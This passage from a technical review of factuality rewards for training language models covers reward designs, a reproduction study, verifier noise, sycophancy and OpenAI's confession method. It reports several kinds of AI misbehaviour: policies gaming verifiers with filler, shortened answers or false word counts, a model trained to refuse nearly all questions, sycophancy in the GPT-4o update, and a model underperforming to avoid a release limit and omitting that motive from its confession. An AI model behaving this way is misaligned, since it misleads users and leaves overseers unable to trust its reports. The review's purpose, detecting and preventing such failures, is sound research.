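Baichuan, a Chinese company, used a third design for a medical model that it released in 2026. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with simply subtracting the share of false claims from a reward for good medical advice. The model can lower that share by adding true statements of little value, and a strict penalty makes it so cautious that it stops learning difficult reasoning.

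The main part of Dou and colleagues' reward is a task score from 0 to 1, which a judge model computes using a list of weighted criteria for each case. A separate verifier checks each claim against medical sources and marks it supported, refuted or uncertain. Both refuted and uncertain claims count as errors. Different answers to the same medical question often repeat the same claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them. As the store grew, it covered about 80% of claims, so checking added negligible training time. The system also reuses verdicts for claims with similar wording, and Dou and colleagues warn that this can confuse two statements that differ only in a dose.

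To limit dilution, the system merges claims that mean nearly the same thing and weights each remaining claim by its greatest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that are wrong. Suppose an answer has four central claims with weight 0.9, one of them wrong, and six marginal true claims with weight 0.3. The weighted error share is 17%, compared with 10% if all claims count equally. Ten more marginal true claims would reduce the weighted share to 11% and the unweighted share to 5%.

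The weights slow dilution but don't stop it, and they may not reflect how important a claim is. A claim gets a high weight if it closely matches some sentence in the answer, whether or not the patient needed to know it. A short sentence containing only one trivial fact matches that fact very closely, so filler in separate sentences could get a high weight and dilute errors almost as much as before. Merging claims does remove the reward for repetition.

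To limit excessive caution, the size of the penalty depends on the task score:

share of penalty applied = σ(10 · (task score − 0.85) / 0.20)

total reward = task score − share applied · weighted error share.

The share is near zero for task scores below 0.75 and near one above 0.95. Suppose answers A and B earn task scores of 0.60 and 0.70, and all their claims have equal weight. The penalty barely applies, so B wins because it is more useful. If they earn 0.90 and 0.95 instead, the totals are 0.81 for A and 0.70 for B, and A wins because it is more accurate. The policy therefore learns to give good advice before it has to get the facts right.

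The formula has an awkward consequence in between:

| Task score | Share of penalty applied | Total with 5% errors | Total with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.900 | 0.751 |

With 5% errors, better advice always raises the total. With 20% errors, the total falls as the task score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so the policy could score higher by giving slightly worse advice and avoiding the penalty. This happens whenever the weighted error share exceeds 8%. Without the factual reward, Baichuan's model made errors at about that rate, so the problem was probably small for that model. A developer whose model makes many more errors should use a more gradual transition.

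In the reported results, adding the factual reward lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and of uncertain claims from 3.6% to 2.1%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison of training runs, a fixed penalty reduced errors about as much as the graded one but severely damaged medical reasoning. That comparison changed both the weighting of claims and the size of the penalty, so it can't show which change helped. The error rates also come from a more careful version of the checking procedure that supplied the reward.

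Dou and colleagues then probed the model directly and compared its false claims with the knowledge it appeared to have. After training on the factual reward, 44.9% of the remaining false claims matched errors in that knowledge, a larger share than before. The training seems mainly to have removed errors the model already had the knowledge to avoid, without teaching it many new facts.

### Which design suits which purpose

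The all-or-nothing reward suits a model that already answers well and whose users would rather hear less than hear something false, such as when they ask about drug doses or legal deadlines. It requires a policy that already writes some flawless answers, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer has the same score. If 35% of answers to a question are flawless, as with the 10-claim answers above, only about 3% of groups of eight contain no flawless answer. If 1.5% are flawless, as with the 40-claim answers, 89% of groups contain none. A developer can measure the share of flawless answers on existing answers before training. Checking only for contradictions raises the share that pass but lets more false claims through.

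Partial credit is better for long reports, because almost every answer contains some error and the policy still needs to learn that one error is better than ten. It should be paired with a relevance judge, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' results suggest starting without a detail term. If the answers then contain too little detail and the developer can say what an answer should contain, a checklist is a better remedy than a larger λ.

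Baichuan's design makes most sense when a model is still learning a demanding task and the developer can reliably measure success at it. The penalty for false statements disappears when the task score is low, so a medical answer that doesn't address the question can contain any number of them and lose almost no reward. The developer would therefore need another safeguard, such as checking each answer before users see it.

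## Checking whether the gains are real

Each experiment on factual rewards used its own starting model, questions and verifier, so the published gains can't be compared directly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of any of them. When they trained all five from the same starting model, none substantially improved on it.

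The five are FLAME, FactAlign, the summed reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which the study calls FactGRPO), KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers.

### KnowRL and FAITH

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with GRPO on a reward with three parts. The first is +1 or −1 for format. The second is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer. The third is the share of claims in the model's written reasoning that a verifier finds supported. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the second part averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing gets a higher reward on that part, on average, whenever p is below two thirds.

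On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions with short answers, training reduced one model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of right answers stayed at about 1.7%. The reward for accurate reasoning contributed little to the fall in wrong answers, which still dropped to 60.7% without it. When Ren and colleagues penalized refusals as heavily as wrong answers, 78.7% of the answers were wrong.

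*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the model can answer each question and states the result in words in the prompt. The model first answers every training question six times. It counts as having the knowledge if any answer is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing, even if they all repeat one mistake. The PPO reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty between −2 and +2 that depends on the model's state of knowledge about the question. Every answer to the same question gets the same bonus or penalty, so their rewards differ only by correctness. The formula gives no credit for refusing.

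After PPO, another model revises the answers using Wikipedia passages. The full system correctly answered 74.3% of the questions classed as known to Llama 3 8B, compared with 61.5% after ordinary imitation training. Imitation training with the state in the prompt reached 72.3%. PPO then added 1.5 percentage points, and the revision with Wikipedia passages added 0.5.

### Repeating the original experiments

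Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its own set-up, using the released code, data and models where they existed. They wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released material, and only the FAITH team had replied by publication.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME: win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% | substitute reward models and judge |
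| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points | general-purpose training data left out |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% | none in the model |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% | about a tenth of the training steps |
| FAITH: gain from PPO | +1.2 points | +0.3 points | about a fifth of a pass through the data |

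In a replication, FLAME improved accuracy on biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary training, about half the published gain of 5.6 points. The replication did not confirm that FLAME preserves helpfulness, though this may be because it used substitute reward models.

KnowRL's score reproduced best, but it is misleading because it ignores refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, compared with 10.2% for its starting model, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy rose anyway, because it got two of 35 attempts right, compared with nine of 449 before training. The model hadn't learned to answer more questions correctly, though many users would still prefer it because its wrong answers fell from 440 to 33.

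When the researchers trained KnowRL themselves, four runs ended with the model refusing 97 to 100% of the time. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, and the other two skipped the imitation stage that should come first. With the paper's learning rate and the imitation stage, refusals stayed near 0.2% during training.

### Comparing all five on one model

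In the second experiment, every method started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the model's original parameters unchanged. VeriScore checked the long answers against web search results. A judge model graded short answers to SimpleQA and to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
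|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

The precision figures are averages of each answer's precision, so they differ from supported claims divided by total claims. In the "relevant claims only" columns, a supported claim earns no credit if a language model judges it irrelevant to the question.

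FactGRPO's F1 on relevant claims rose by 0.017, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain depends on K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall. The researchers had fixed K at 20, and the gain is no longer significant at 23. FAITH's precision on relevant claims is also significantly higher than the untrained model's, but its biographies contain fewer than one claim on average.

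Most of the large changes came before reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6%, and KnowRL's precision on biographies to 27.0%. For the methods tested at both stages, reinforcement learning changed long-answer precision and F1 by less than three points. The comparison therefore depends as much on the examples each method imitates as on its reward.

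### How the rewards can go wrong

Filler can earn a high reward under FactGRPO. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The factual part of the reward came to 0.93, the score that 13 supported claims out of 13 would earn (13/14). If the model had stopped after the admission, it would have earned zero because it would have made no supported claims. The relevance judge's 0.1 is too small to correct this.

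Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36 to 46% range for methods that wrote at length. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. The reward barely rose during training, from an average of 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last. The reward can be exploited, but these results give little sign that the policy learned to do so in this short run. The Suarez answer comes from an earlier run without the relevance judge.

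FAITH's answers shrank to a few words. The average biography had 274 words before training, three after imitation and still three after PPO, because the examples it imitated were short answers to quiz questions. The reward didn't reverse this because it accepts any answer that the reference answer contains, so "Borden" would pass for "Robert Borden". FAITH's precision on general factual requests was 78.1% excluding answers without claims, but 10.1% when those answers were counted as zero.

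On long questions, KnowRL wrote more claims than the untrained model instead of refusing, and fewer of them were supported. Only the reward's verdict on the final answer still gave a training signal there, because the model never produced the required format and the factual part looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which the open questions didn't supply.

### How far to trust the measurements

Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual requests, for every method that answered at length. Precision on biographies fell more, by about 20 points, when the researchers checked claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, because the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. With this change, FactGRPO also went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

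VeriScore also varies from run to run. When run on the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It also counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims about one person, and accepted song titles alone as claims about a singer.

Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims independently, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where both gave the same label on support, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. The study's precision figures are therefore probably too low. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography, or 43%. If the audit's error rates apply there, the true share is roughly

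0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.62.

This correction is rough because the audit mixed biographies with other answers and the two people agreed with each other on only 78% of claims. But an error of this size is far larger than most differences between methods. The relevance filter had a similar bias. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the answers probably contain less filler than the filtered scores suggest.

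### What the study refutes

The study gives good reason to doubt that a developer can make a model more factual by training a small adapter with one of these methods for a few hundred steps. It also shows that the gain in KnowRL's released model comes from refusing more often, with no increase in right answers.

The shared comparison doesn't show that the methods fail when trained as originally designed. FactGRPO training ran for 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and updated only an adapter. Each method was run only once, on one 8-billion-parameter model. FLAME's central idea is to train a model to imitate its own answers, but here the model imitated answers from Llama 2 70B, so the comparison hardly tests that idea. A modest gain can also fail to reach statistical significance, particularly with a verifier this noisy.

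The study didn't test Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards, the all-or-nothing reward or BALTO. Its evidence against them is indirect. These methods also rely on automatic checks, and published gains in this field have been hard to repeat.

### Signs of gaming

Precision can rise in several ways that don't make answers more useful. Each leaves a trace in some other number.

| What the policy does | Number that reveals it | Repair |
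|---|---|---|
| Shortens its answers | supported claims per answer | reward coverage of a checklist, or set a minimum length |
| Adds filler | precision with and without irrelevant claims | credit only statements that are both correct and needed |
| States vague truths | precision after removing claims that are true of almost anyone | weight claims by how informative they are |
| Repeats itself | distinct claims as a share of all claims | merge claims that imply one another before counting |
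| Refuses | abstention rate, and right answers per 100 questions | lower the reward for refusing |

If a report gives only precision, readers can easily miss that the answers have become shorter. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiment with rewards for short and long answers, MiMo-7B's precision on questions about a document rose from 85.2% to 95.4%. However, its answers shrank from 14.2 claims to 6.2 on average, so it lost about half of its supported claims.

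Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much vague and repetitive text can inflate a score. They trained models to write biographies full of obvious facts, or of the same fact in different words. With Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, vague ones 83.0% and repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, which has very little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% with vague biographies.

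Their remedy, CORE, selects claims before the verifier checks them. It gives little weight to a claim that follows from statements such as "this person exists", then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With CORE, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the vague ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's vague biographies fell to 0.7%. On medical questions, though, CORE lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

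CORE's main filter doesn't check whether a claim is needed to answer the question. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward called FORK, which starts from a checklist for each question. Each checklist item has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences all say that Mary I's father was Henry VIII, each gets a third. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold that a language model sets for the answer. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with checklist coverage in an F score.

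They compared FORK with a reward for coverage alone, starting from Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions:

| Reward | Checklist coverage | Precision | Win rate against starting model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two added items against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

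Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the checklist barely helped, presumably because two items carry little weight among many. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage without the padding. However, Ryu and colleagues found that it scored about the same as the starting model in separate ratings of factual correctness. A developer who wants more accurate answers might need to replace the language model that judges correctness with a verifier that looks up evidence.

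Refusal has a price that the developer can set directly. With rewards c for a right answer, r for a refusal and w for a wrong one, refusing pays better when the chance of being right is below

(r − w) / (c − w).

KnowRL's values give a threshold of two thirds. Cutting the refusal reward from +1 to 0 would lower the threshold to one third, and cutting it to −1 would remove the threshold. The right setting depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Developers should also expect refusals to increase early in training. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' training logs, wrong answers on a trivia test fell sharply within 40 steps, but accuracy didn't clearly rise until after that.

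### Testing a trained model

The final evaluation needs a verifier that was not used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on their fast version of VeriScore and tested on the original, which guards against quirks of one implementation. But both versions split answers into claims in the same way and neither measures relevance, so a policy that exploits those features would get undeservedly high scores from both. It would be better to use a verifier with a different model and different evidence, alongside a judge that compares whole answers.

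In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that gains under weak training verifiers disappeared when a panel of stronger models did the grading. Stronger training verifiers reduced the problem, but answers still became more complete while their correctness and relevance declined. This happened because the checklists mostly rewarded the presence of information, and even a good verifier can't correct for faults that the reward doesn't measure.

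*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries and checked whether the automatic scores changed. Before training, a developer can easily run the same test on a candidate verifier, and can also try adding a true but irrelevant paragraph or repeating a correct sentence. If any of these changes raises the score, the model may well learn to make them during reinforcement learning.

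The report on a trained model should include the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer alongside precision, and the abstention rate alongside accuracy. It should also include the scoring rule for answers without claims. Evaluators should choose K before anyone sees the results. Running the same tests after the imitation stage, before reward training, shows which changes the reward caused.

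People then need to check a sample of claims from both the starting and the trained model, without knowing which model wrote a claim or what the verifier decided. Checking both matters because the verifier may make more mistakes on one model's claims than on the other's. Suppose it accepts 60% of each model's claims, all of them true, but 20% of the starting model's rejected claims are also true, compared with 35% of the trained model's. The share of true claims then rises from 68% to 74%, but the automatic score shows no gain. Checking a hundred rejected claims from each model would measure rates like these to within about nine points, so detecting a difference of a few points takes several hundred.

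Finally, the training needs repeating, because the same recipe can give different results when only the random seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change the researchers tested. In the weakest run, the model often failed to give its answer in the requested form. Scores varied less in *SD-Search* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on large test sets and over 2 points on a set of 125 questions. With a standard deviation of about one point, a single run can't establish a gain like FactGRPO's 0.017 in F1, which is 1.7 points. Averaging three runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points,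 which would make a gain of that size credible if it remained in the average.

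## Whether a separate reward protects accuracy and honesty

Even if these checks confirm a gain in accuracy, the gain can disappear when the developer adds another reward or changes a reward's weight. The argument for a separate accuracy reward is that it prevents this. On this view, a single preference score mixes accuracy with approval, and scoring accuracy separately makes any loss visible. Training on that separate score then stops the policy from trading accuracy for approval, and a policy that stays accurate also stays honest.

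Preference scores mix accuracy with how pleasant an answer is to read, and *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests how this could produce sycophancy. When a rater marks an answer down, the score doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or just uncomfortable to read, so training may discourage both kinds of answer. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to measure accuracy separately, since a fact-checker's score doesn't fall when a true statement is unwelcome. The argument that a separate reward protects accuracy and honesty is weaker, because the effect on accuracy depends on how the developer uses the measurement, and an accurate answer can still be dishonest.

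### Four degrees of protection

Suppose again that a user writes, "The Sun has no effect on the tides, does it?" An answer that agrees gets a preference score of 0.9, and one that corrects the user gets 0.4. A verifier gives the agreeing answer 0 for accuracy and the correction 1.

| Protection | Effect on the agreeing answer | How accuracy can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measurement | training favours it, but the developer can see the error | nobody acts on the measurement |
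| Weighted term | it loses if accuracy has a weight above 0.5 | approval grows, or the error is a small part of a long answer |
| Gate or minimum | it fails, however much the user likes it | the verifier misses the error |
| Separate output with its own reward | training may favour it, but a second output earns reward for admitting the fault | the policy doesn't know that it is wrong |

Developers already measure accuracy and honesty separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a chapter on hallucinations and puts its tests of deception, including one with a broken search tool, under alignment. Separate measurements let a company notice when one gets worse while the other improves, but they change the model only if a bad result leads to more training or stops a release.

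A weighted accuracy term does affect training, but a high enough preference score can outweigh the penalty for errors. In the tides example, the correction scores 0.4 plus the accuracy weight, so it beats the agreeing answer when that weight is above 0.5. But the preference score has no upper limit, while the accuracy score cannot exceed 1. If the policy produces a more charming agreeing answer that scores 1.6, the weight has to exceed 1.2. Long answers can require an even larger weight. If the agreeing answer has ten claims and only the one about the Sun is false, its accuracy is 0.9, and the weight would have to exceed 5 to overcome the original 0.5 gap in preference scores. Similarly, winning the judge's comparison could outweigh extra errors under Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' summed reward.

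Weighted terms are still useful. When Wu and colleagues left out the factual reward, training made their policy less accurate. Adding a reward also doesn't always lower performance on the others. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards, one for matching the written prompt and one for human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, but training on both, after normalising each separately with GDPO, raised both scores. The images also matched their prompts better than after the same amount of training on the prompt-matching reward alone.

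A policy may also find an unintended way to satisfy the extra reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divided the reward into parts to reduce sycophancy and trained with GRPO. In the first version, the reward rose for a while, then training became unstable and the answers shrank to almost nothing. Answers that short leave little room for flattery, but they aren't very useful. Setting a minimum length stabilised training.

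A gate stops a high preference score from making up for a false claim. An answer gets its preference score only if the verifier finds no false claim, and otherwise gets a fixed low reward. The fixed reward must be lower than anything a passing answer could earn. If it were 0, for example, a false answer would beat a true one with a preference score of −0.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward is a gate of this kind without the preference score. Baichuan's design applies the factual penalty only to answers that already give good advice, so it protects usefulness from the accuracy reward more than it protects accuracy from the reward for usefulness.

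The weak point of a gate is its verifier. If the verifier misses one false answer in five, the missed answers are scored on approval alone, and training will favour the kinds of error that the verifier misses.

A developer can also limit errors across all answers together. Safe RLHF, a method for balancing helpfulness against harm, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it treats as a cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the training problem as

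maximise (average helpfulness − β · KL divergence), subject to average cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest average cost that the developer accepts. The cost could just as well be the share of false claims. The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract the cost from the reward and keep raising its weight while the average exceeds the limit. In effect, this is a weighted term whose weight adjusts to however much approval errors can earn.

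But the limit applies only to the average. With τ at 10%, the policy could answer half of all questions perfectly and still meet the limit if 20% of its claims in the other half were false. If few users state false beliefs, the policy could agree with nearly all of those beliefs and stay within the limit. One stricter later variant requires the limit to hold with high probability, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

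### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of a weighted mixture of rewards happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which it chooses by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

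This can happen without anyone lowering the primary reward's weight. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary reward favours a correction over agreement by 0.30, the thumbs signal shifts the balance 0.20 towards agreement, and another change shifts it a further 0.15. With either change alone, the correction still scores higher, by 0.10 or 0.15. With both, agreement scores higher by 0.05. A developer who tests each change separately would therefore approve both.

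OpenAI also didn't disclose what the primary reward measured, whether any signal scored factual accuracy separately, how much each change contributed, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the changes. It called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that adding an approval signal can disrupt a mixture of reward signals that previously worked, but we can't tell from it whether a separate accuracy reward would have prevented the problem or was among the signals that lost influence.

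The tests before release also failed to catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But those trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to block releases.

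Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat hallucination, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release. These checks apply to the finished model, so they can work even if the training rewards are badly balanced.

A reward for factual accuracy would have missed much of this behaviour in any case. For example, if a user is furious with a colleague and the model replies that the user is right to be angry and should resign today, the reply may contain no factual claims to check.

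### When accuracy and honesty differ

An answer is accurate if its claims are true. It is honest if what the model says agrees with what it has reason to believe or has done. For a language model, "believe" is shorthand, for example for an answer that it gives consistently when asked many times. Four invented answers about Mary I show how the two can differ:

| Case | What the model writes | Honest? | Factual reward |
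|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | Mary was born in 1515, the year it gives every time (the right year is 1516) | yes | penalty |
| Lucky guess | she died in November, stated as a fact, although its answers vary and it happens to be right | no | full reward |
| Misleading selection | asked whether Mary tolerated other faiths, it mentions only her statement in 1553 that she wouldn't compel her subjects to follow her religion | no | full reward |
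| Stated doubt | "She may have married Philip in 1555, but I'm not sure" (it was 1554) | yes | depends on the verifier |

An answer about Mary I's reign that leaves out the roughly 280 Protestants burned under her is misleading, even if every claim in it is true and its factual precision is 100%. A completeness checklist could catch the omission if it included the burnings, so completeness matters for honesty as well as usefulness.

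The reward for stating doubt depends heavily on details of the scoring. If the program that extracts claims drops "may have", the verifier receives an ordinary false claim. The reward for leaving the date out and admitting ignorance also varies between designs. A bare "I don't know" earns the full reward in Chen, Asai and colleagues' design but no factual reward in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues'.

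Over many questions, a factual reward can still discourage dishonest guessing, since most guesses about things the model doesn't know are wrong. It works better if the model can also earn reward for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose the model gives a probability p that its claim is true. The reward is 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 on average if it claims certainty, but 0.79 if it says 30%. The average reward is always highest when the stated probability equals the real one. This rewards the model for admitting that it is guessing, but it still penalizes sincere mistakes and gives full reward to a misleading selection of true claims.

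Another approach rewards a model for giving its own view instead of the user's, without checking either against evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method originally designed for surveys. Each response in a group includes an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than predicted.

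The paper proves that, under its assumptions and in large enough groups, responses based on the model's own information earn a higher average reward than responses that repeat the user's view. If some of the group is sycophantic, the average reward is positive for honest responses and negative for sycophantic ones. The proof compares rewards for fixed patterns of behaviour, and the paper notes that it doesn't establish which behaviour training will produce. Even if training works as hoped, the reward would not discourage a misconception shared by a whole group of honest responses.

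### Matching claims to confidence

*Only Say What You Know* uses confidence to decide what goes into the answer. Its method, calibration-aware generation, lets a reasoning model consider doubtful ideas while it thinks and teaches it to leave most of them out of what it finally writes. It has no accuracy reward. The training data come from the model's own reasoning:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
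2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step gets the label "reliable" if the supported share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, without adding anything new.
4. The model learns to imitate the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer together.

After training, the model writes the labels itself without needing search. In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing that wasn't in the original. Smaller models then go through a second training stage, in which a larger trained model guides them word by word through their own attempts.

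The table compares the method's average results over five sets of questions with those of the summed reward and the all-or-nothing reward. Recall counts supported claims up to a fixed number.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: recall | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Llama 3.1 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Summed reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
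| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Calibration-aware, both stages | 69.7% | 76.8% | – | – |

Neither reward improved precision by more than 2.5 points, whereas the first stage of calibration-aware training raised it by 10.6 points for Qwen and 7.5 for Llama. Training the models to refuse when they were likely to be wrong did far worse than either reward. It cut Qwen's F1 from 65.6% to 30.2%, because a refusal leaves out everything the model does know.

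The comparison probably understates what the rewards can do. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported that their reward greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's false claims, but in this comparison it barely changed precision. The question sets and verifiers differ, and failed reproductions are common in this field, so it isn't clear which result is typical. GPT-5 also helped write the training answers for calibration-aware generation, and the same claim-checking method produced both the training labels and the final scores.

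The capped recall figures probably miss some lost detail too, since the final answers became 56 to 63% shorter in the three Qwen models the paper measured.

The model seems to use its labels. When the researchers randomly switched unreliable labels to reliable, answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. For Qwen3-14B, F1 on biographies was 54.7% with the full first stage, 48.1% without the labels and 46.5% when the model learned the labels but kept its original answers.

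The threshold determines how cautious the answers are. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the paper, which suggests 0.4. That cut-off is right if omitting a claim scores zero and a false claim loses two thirds as many points as a true one gains. At 0.4, a step with five claims counts as reliable even if VeriScore supports only two of them. VeriScore rejects many true claims, so the share that is true is probably higher, but "reliable" still overstates how accurate such a step is.

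The method helps reduce guessing, because the model learns to recognise and drop the kinds of statement it tends to get wrong. But it does little to show readers what the model was unsure about. GPT-5's instructions allowed it to soften or omit doubtful content, and anything omitted appears only in the reasoning, which users may never see.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without trading it off against other goals. After answering, the model is prompted to write a confession, in which it lists what the answer should have done, judges whether the answer did each of these things, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score is used to train only the confession. Admitting that it broke an instruction therefore raises the model's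 reward for the confession and leaves its reward for the answer unchanged.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a policy that cheats in its answer might still confess. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the policy can instead show how it cheated. Honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time. Checking one admitted fault is also much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

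OpenAI tested this by asking a model to write texts whose sentences had set word counts, such as alternating between 12 and 18. A weak judge model that counted badly scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the false count. During training, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the model's confession rate for wrong answers rose to nearly 100%. Because the same judge scored both outputs, a better judge for the confessions can't explain the difference.

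OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had broken an instruction in 40% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 11% of its violations.

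Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to name the behaviour as a failure, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Results got worse on one test, which told the model that it wouldn't be released if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. Like the misleading selection of facts about Mary, these confessions are true but omit the part that matters most.

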